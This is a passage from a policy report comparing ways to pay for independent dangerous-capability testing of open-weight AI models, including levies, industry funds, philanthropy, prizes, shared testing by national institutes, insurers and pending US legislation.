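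The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories legal protection to cooperate on security, including on preventing others from copying their models. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The timing is good because the evaluation would come before the release. Legislators could also require laboratories that claim the protection to pay into a common fund.

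The trade would do little to improve coverage by itself. Chinese developers don't need the protection, so they would have no reason to accept its conditions. The Institute hopes that regular American releases will draw users away from Chinese models, which might reduce the number that need a full test. But the trade would also create more capable open-weight models, which attackers could use too.

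Kalkar and colleagues describe in more detail how a fund should work. They study independent verification organisations, which are licensed evaluators that check whether an AI system meets set criteria, and they draw on five existing institutions.

| Institution | Who pays | Relevance to open-weight testing |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Dependable income, but only from companies within the law's reach |
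| UK Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an expert review of a financial firm | The firm under review | Could pay for extra tests after a worrying result |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content moderation | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on it for more |
| International Accord, on safety in textile factories | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | Smaller companies could pay less, but nobody has to join |
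| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Public and private money can be combined if separate committees review the work |

Meta initially put $130 million into its trust to fund six years of appeals about posts and accounts, or almost $22 million a year. That is nearly twice the cost of the example programme. The sum needed to test open-weight models is therefore well within what a large technology company will pay when it sees a reason to.

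Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them. Companies could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the results, and keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

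These rules would make a hosting levy much more trustworthy. Kalkar and colleagues already suggest that companies which use AI should eventually contribute alongside developers. But their full design includes bodies to certify evaluators, validate methods and settle disputes, many of which don't exist yet. Five organisations with three staff each would cost $3 million a year at the example salary, more than a quarter of the cost of the testing programme. An open-weight fund could start with less, because evaluators who have the weights rarely need anyone to settle disputes over access to the model.

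Their emphasis on context also doesn't fully suit open-weight models. They want each finding to apply to a particular system and use, such as a tutoring program in a school. Such findings help a school or bank decide what to buy, but a dangerous-capability test also has to cover uses that nobody intended.

### Donations, computing and prizes

Philanthropy does well on coverage and can be quick if the donor commits the money in advance. METR's recent $71 million in commitments would pay for the example programme for more than six years, if METR had no other work. An endowment would last longer, but if it could safely pay out 4 per cent a year, it would need $280 million to produce $11.2 million a year. Few donors give that much for one purpose, and the income would not keep up if the cost of testing tripled.

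Donated or public computing would save the example programme about $2.8 million in tokens and rented servers, about a quarter of its total cost, but the evaluator would still need money to pay staff. The National AI Research Resource pilot, led by the US National Science Foundation, has given researchers access to computing from public agencies and companies. Free computing can also arrive late if researchers have to apply separately for each model. A standing allocation would avoid that delay. A public computing centre is also more independent than a cloud company that sells the model under test.

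Prizes work best for finding unexpected problems. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. A government or foundation could run such a contest on a foreign model without asking the developer. The money would arrive soon after the model's release if the organiser had the rules and judges ready.

But a contest can't replace a systematic test. If nobody claims the prize, the model might be safe, or the best teams might have been too busy to enter. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, as a bounty does, because this gives evaluators an interest in the result. Contestants also pay for their own work. If 20 teams each spend $20,000 competing for a $100,000 prize, they spend $400,000 in total, and most get nothing back. For biological weapons, an open contest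 could encourage the research it aims to prevent.

### Sharing the cost between governments

National institutes could agree on who tests which release. If four institutes each fully test the same 12 models at $330,000 per model, they spend $15.8 million between them. If one institute tests each model and another repeats a tenth of the work as a check, the total is $4.4 million, and the savings would pay for the whole example programme for a year.

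Özcan and colleagues see the international network of institutes as a way to coordinate expertise and resources, and note that the institutes have different priorities. Britain's institute concentrates on the most capable models, while Singapore's appears more interested in particular applications. These differences could make it easier to divide the work, with one institute leading on cyber tests and another on testing products in use, but they could also leave a dangerous domain that no institute is willing to take on.

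Coverage and timing would be good, provided the institutes agreed on the rota before a release. Growth would be harder, because every member would have to find more money as costs rose, and each would still be tempted to let the others do so. Agreeing on contributions for several years at a time would help, as would giving full results first to the members that pay. Any warning the public needs should still come out immediately.

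### Buyers and insurers

Large buyers could refuse to use open-weight models that have not been independently evaluated. A government might require an evaluation from every host that sells to its agencies, which would give hosts a reason to pay for tests of Chinese models too. But the rule would cover only the models those buyers want, and the money would probably not arrive until some time after a model's release. If each host could choose its own tester, the rule would also recreate the problem with credit ratings.

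Legal advantages can have a similar effect. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that creates a pilot with up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This incentive should be stronger for a company that fears being sued than for a developer in another country that simply publishes a file.

Insurers might have a stronger motive to pay for evaluations. Car insurers fund crash tests because they pay when people crash. Similarly, a company that insures hospitals and banks against cyberattacks pays when an attacker uses an open-weight model against one of them, wherever the model came from. Insurers could fund cyber tests jointly and use the results to decide which defences customers must have. They have less reason to fund biology tests, because their policies would not cover most of the damage from an epidemic.

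### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three bills in the US Congress would each create a system for evaluating frontier models. Hashim and colleagues describe their main differences. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

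Their comparison does not cover who would pay for the tests or how the bills treat open-weight models. The sponsors' statement on the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also omits both points. The choice of tester gives some indication of who is likely to pay. Government evaluators would need public money unless Congress added a fee. Developers could pay the verification organisations that assess them, which would make the rules for choosing those organisations very important.

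Under the MONITOR Act, an American developer would have to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model. But if a foreign developer published open weights abroad, the US government could probably act only against domestic companies that hosted or used them. The government would still need to pay for tests to know when to act.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That delay is more than twice as long as UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so there may be time to add a testing fund that covers open-weight models from any country.

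Some states have moved faster, but their laws mostly address other problems. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. In September 2026, California passed a law setting up a system for recognising verification organisations, but it doesn't require any developer to use one.

### Comparing the options

A public budget is the quickest option to start, because governments already have institutes that can test published weights. A hosting levy would take legislation but could later provide part of the money without an annual funding request. Paying both into a separately governed fund would protect testing if hosting revenue fell or a government lost interest. Donors could cover the first year while lawmakers debate the levy, and free computing would reduce the bill under any of these arrangements.

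| Arrangement | Covers free foreign models? | Is the tester independent of the payer? | Is the money there in time? | Does it grow with the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Yes | From developers, but not necessarily from politicians | Yes, if approved in advance | Only if legislators agree |
| Compulsory developer fees | Only developers with business in the country | Yes, if a separate body assigns testers | Yes, if due before release | Yes, if the regulator can raise them |
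| Hosting levy | Yes | Yes, if hosts don't choose testers | Yes, with a reserve | Partly; income follows hosting revenue |
| Voluntary industry fund | If members agree | Only with an independent administrator | Yes, while members keep paying | Only if members agree |
| Philanthropy | Yes | From developers, but testers may depend on one donor | Yes, with a standing grant | Only if donors agree |
| Donated or public computing | Yes | Better from a public centre than from a company selling the model | Only with a standing allocation | Partly; it doesn't pay staff |
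| Prizes and bounties | Yes | Partly; contestants earn more by finding faults | Soon after release, if prepared | Only if the sponsor adds money |
| Shared programme of national institutes | Yes | From developers, but not necessarily from governments | Yes, with an agreed rota | Only if members agree |
| Requirements from large buyers | Only models they want to use | Only if hosts can't choose the tester | Often late | Partly, as purchases increase |
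| Joint fund of cyber insurers | Yes, for cyber tests | Mostly | Yes, with a standing fund | Probably, if claims rise too |
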